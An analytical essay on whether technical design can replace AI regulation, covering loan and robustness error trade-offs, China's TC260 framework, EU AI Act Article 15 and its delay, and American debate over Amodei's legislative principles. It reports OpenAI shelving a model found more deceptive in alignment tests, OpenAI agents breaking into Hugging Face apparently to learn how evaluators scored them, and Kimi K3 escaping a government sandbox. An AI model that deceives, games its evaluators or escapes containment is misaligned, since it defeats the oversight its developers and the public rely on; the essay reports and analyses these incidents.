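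Design can do most about honest error. A network that had learned what wolves look like would need no rule about snow. But every useful system makes some mistakes, and somebody has to choose which. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans and 100 of them would default. On a strict setting, the bank's model catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly refuses 90 good applicants. On a lenient setting, it catches 60 and wrongly refuses 30. If a default costs the bank $10,000 and a good loan earns it $1,000, the mistakes cost

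strict: 20 × $10,000 + 90 × $1,000 = $290,000

lenient: 40 × $10,000 + 30 × $1,000 = $430,000

The bank will choose the strict setting, and 60 more creditworthy people will go without a loan. A better model would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the bank would still decide how to trade one kind against the other, and its accounts would not include the losses of everyone affected.

Defending against attack involves a similar choice. In July 2026, the most robust network on the RobustBench list got 75.28% of attacked pictures right but did 5.9 percentage points worse than the best ordinary networks on unaltered ones. Assume that attackers always defeat the ordinary network, and let a be the share of pictures that come from attackers. The robust network is then right more often when

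75.28 × a > 5.9 × (1 − a)

which means when a is above about 7%. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the robust network is the better choice once a passes about 0.8%. An engineer can calculate these thresholds, but nothing in either network reveals how often criminals will attack it or how much damage they will do. The owner of a photo album can safely guess. A carmaker's guess also affects pedestrians.

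Technical design is least effective against misuse. A model can't distinguish a fraudster's request for an email from a project manager's if the wording is identical. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest guide from China's cybersecurity standards committee, warns that people can disable, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that no developer can repair every copy. It also says that outsiders can hardly audit the rules of closed models. A government that relied on design to prevent misuse would therefore depend on safeguards that people can remove or that it can hardly inspect.

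Loss of control looks like the best case for the strong claim, because a law can't deter a machine, so whatever restrains it directly has to be technical. But the people who build and run the machine decide whether to use that restraint, and the law can restrain them. The builders also aren't confident that design will be enough. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned on 30 November that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people were far from able to understand it. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to prove their safeguards before passing each one.

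### Technology and management in China's framework

China's official guidance presents technical and institutional remedies as complementary. TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, under the direction of the national cyberspace regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes the framework's core logic as classifying risks, responding with technology and governing comprehensively. The chapters follow that order, so someone who read only the headings might conclude that technology comes first and governance deals with the remaining risks.

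The principles at the front rule out that reading. Principle 1.3, on integrating technology and management, calls for both throughout the development and use of AI. It also calls for clear and separate responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users, backed by government supervision, industry self-discipline and public scrutiny. Principle 1.5, on preventing loss of control, combines laws and technical monitoring in one system of warning and emergency response. The Chinese text has roughly six pages on technical measures and five on governance.

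TC260's explanation of why models state falsehoods is close to Zhang's: models fit a complex world from limited data, the theory of machine perception and understanding still needs breakthroughs, and judgements based on statistics can't be wholly reliable. But its framework addresses security before those breakthroughs are made, and includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents that companies are already deploying.

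The Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, in OhmyNews, compares that appendix to a personnel system. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person approves its high-risk operations, and when the organisation retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and stops any processes left running. Software can enforce most of this. But an approval step does not protect anyone if the person approving is too busy to read the request or has no authority to refuse it, and a better model would not fix either problem.

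TC260's framework lists other countries' export controls, which can cut off supplies of chips and software, among the risks inherent in AI. The design of AI cannot remedy this risk, since even a perfectly robust and explainable network would not help a company that could not buy the chips to run it. The framework is using *anquan* in its broadest sense here, and a foreign reader might consider this a matter of trade policy.

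The framework is guidance rather than law. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman says it sets out recommendations. Its influence comes through other documents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the second version might serve as both a technical reference and a basis for later policy, and SESEC had expected new Chinese standards to follow the first version, according to its *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework*. OhmyNews reports that the framework leads to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to companies' own practice.

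Some of that approach now has legal force or soon will. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, three Chinese government bodies issued a policy in May 2026 that requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which the head of the research group Concordia AI expects to be the first in the world. China relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

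### Article 15 and the missing standards

The European Union imposed a binding duty first and left its technical content to be worked out later. Its AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Article 15 requires every high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout its life. Developers may also have to guard against attacks that the article names, including adversarial examples like the doctored photograph of the Alps.

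Article 15 does not fix how accurate or robust a system has to be. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard benefits from a presumption that it has complied with whatever the standard covers. An inspector could do little without some such detail. Suppose the system sorts job applications, and the standard allows one error in 1,000 and asks for 95% confidence. A system right at the limit would get through n tests without an error with probability 0.999ⁿ, so the inspector needs enough tests to make that figure 5% or less:

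0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05

That means 2,995 applications without a single mistake. An error rate of one in 10,000 would require nearly 30,000. Somebody also has to decide which applications to use and what counts as an error, since two experienced recruiters may disagree about the same candidate. Until a standard settles these things, the company and the inspector could honestly disagree about whether the system is legal. Article 15 also requires both accuracy and robustness, although in the best-defended image networks, improving one somewhat reduces the other.

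These duties were meant to apply from August 2026. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that EU member states approved a postponement on 29 June, after industry and governments doubted that companies and regulators were ready. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

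According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amending regulation gives two reasons for the delay: the harmonised standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the Act. The EU therefore lacked an agreed way to measure compliance and enough officials to enforce it. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission had defended the proposed delay on similar grounds. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, she says that standards, specifications and guidelines have to be in place before the rules apply, and that the Commission is not backing down.

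Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only bought itself time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not fix. Those who want more protection face another problem. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready, but that a system already on the market by then is mostly exempt from the duties unless its maker significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities come under a separate rule. A company could therefore sell a fragile system in November 2027 and have a legal reason not to redesign it.

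Article 15 mainly covers unintentional errors and attacks, the two hazards that Zhang's research addresses. Other parts of the Act cover human oversight and some kinds of misuse. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled and a test that went wrong

Companies sometimes act on safety before the law requires it. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble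 keeping to authorised tasks.

This is good evidence for voluntary technical testing. The test results were specific enough to make OpenAI change a commercial decision, even though it had a strong incentive to keep up with its rivals. The case is also relevant to the argument that companies will always skip safety work unless they are fined. OpenAI gave up at least some revenue, though it may have expected to lose more by releasing a model that customers could not trust.

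But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. An outsider can't tell from the announcement how badly the model failed, or whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard if a competitor had just released something better. Cancelling a release also doesn't remove the risk from a model that people inside the company can still run.

A second OpenAI case shows how much can go wrong before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluators were scoring them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the incident in an investigation published that August. No decision about release could have prevented the break-in, because the testing caused the harm. The apparent motive resembles the pursuit of reward that Højmark and colleagues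 measured in o3.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the incident did little tangible damage but that more capable agents behaving the same way could do far more. The Standard reports a similar problem involving another company, China's Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model bypassed a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) belonging to the British government's AI Security Institute. Public testers evidently need good containment as much as private ones do.

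California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The allegation is unproven. To rule on it, a court may have to decide what safeguards would have been adequate in July 2026, and it will probably need engineers to explain what was possible then. A judgment could make other companies more careful, but it would come long after the break-in.

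Hugging Face told reporters that it had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful for the forensic work, The Standard reports. Technical safeguards meant to hinder attackers therefore seem to have made a victim's investigation harder. A regulator or a developer could give verified defenders wider access, but someone would have to verify them.

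### The argument over a new American law

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), so that work on preventing risks could keep up with the models' abilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation on frontier models, the most capable ones.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or further training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Evaluators based inside each company would have roughly an employee's access. A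 speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Finally, the law would moderate the pace of the whole industry. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, this last principle would let regulators block models that pass certain ability thresholds without matching safeguards.

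His main reason for wanting a law is that good behaviour by most companies is not enough, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Suppose there are six frontier companies and each independently keeps its safety promises with probability 0.95. The chance that all six do is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

so there is about a one in four chance that at least one does not. Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new model for research into greater capabilities. Amodei opposes a full pause, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and safe development is possible.

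David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules against competitors. His reason, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, is that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that build many small custom models can't. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he also objects to a proposed rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use.

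Sacks had made a broader case in September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), a sympathetic column, reprints a post in which he invites Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down whenever they like. He argues that they need nobody's permission because they are the frontier. He adds that they face enormous product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. He also questions METR's independence, saying that it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, and he thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

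OpenAI's cancelled release and Anthropic's delay partly support Sacks, since neither company needed a new law to slow down. His worry about fixed costs is also reasonable, but it is mainly an objection to where the threshold falls, and the right threshold is hard to set. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over four years, so a threshold high enough to spare small companies now would eventually miss models as capable as today's best.

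Sacks relies on liability, which courts enforce by making companies pay, so he is not arguing that technical design can do without legal rules. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that complying with a new law should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules. This makes the charge of regulatory capture somewhat less convincing, because companies that write rules for their own benefit usually want protection from both lawsuits and stricter state rules.

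Other critics find the plan too weak, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* collects several of their objections. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the suggested waiting period of 60 to 90 days would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would have let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. He wants someone to write the strong bill that Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. This would be a fair test of the company's sincerity, though not of the proposal's merit.

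Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that judging models one at a time will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Companies could then carry on as before, but with official approval. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a reluctant company could easily game risk reports. According to him, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

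Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead respond to the danger with a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. None of this has become law. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found only a voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a public affairs professor quoted by Stanton expects the administration to veto whatever they pass.

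### Looking for an exception

In most of these cases, rules depend on technical measurements, and someone must have the power to require and verify technical measures. Applying Article 15 requires a numerical measure of robustness. Before Amodei's waiting period can begin, a regulator must establish that the new model has "significantly greater capabilities" than the old one, though after that it only has to track the time. Even a ban on superintelligence requires a test for whether a machine is superintelligent, and a company close to the threshold would have good reason to dispute that test.

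Rules about how people use AI depend least on such measurements. Since February 2025 the EU has banned social scoring and, with some exceptions, emotion recognition at work. To enforce the second ban, an inspector has to find out whether an employer is using software to read its workers' emotions, but not whether the software is robust or even works. The rule that a bank must call a customer back before a large transfer is similar. Such rules can be enforced before there is a science of measuring safety, though they don't help against an agent that breaks out of a test. Enforcing them still takes some knowledge of technology, since an employer may deny that its "engagement monitor" reads emotions.

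OpenAI's managers kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market because of a test, without a regulator's involvement, but they could have decided the other way. Formally verified software such as seL4 is a better candidate for replacing regulation, because its protection doesn't depend on the goodwill of whoever runs it. Somebody still has to choose it, however, and in the helicopter trials DARPA, which was paying for them, made that choice.

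The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes closest to a real exception. Outsiders checked it thoroughly without a government having to order an inspection. Levent Alpöge wanted others to check the proof, because an unchecked one would have been worth little to him. Anyone could get the full proof, mathematicians already agreed on what it had to establish, and a mistake would have injured nobody. A frontier model has none of these advantages. Its developer keeps the weights secret or releases them for anyone to alter, there is no agreed definition of "safe" for it, and most of the people a failure would hurt have no say in whether it is tested.
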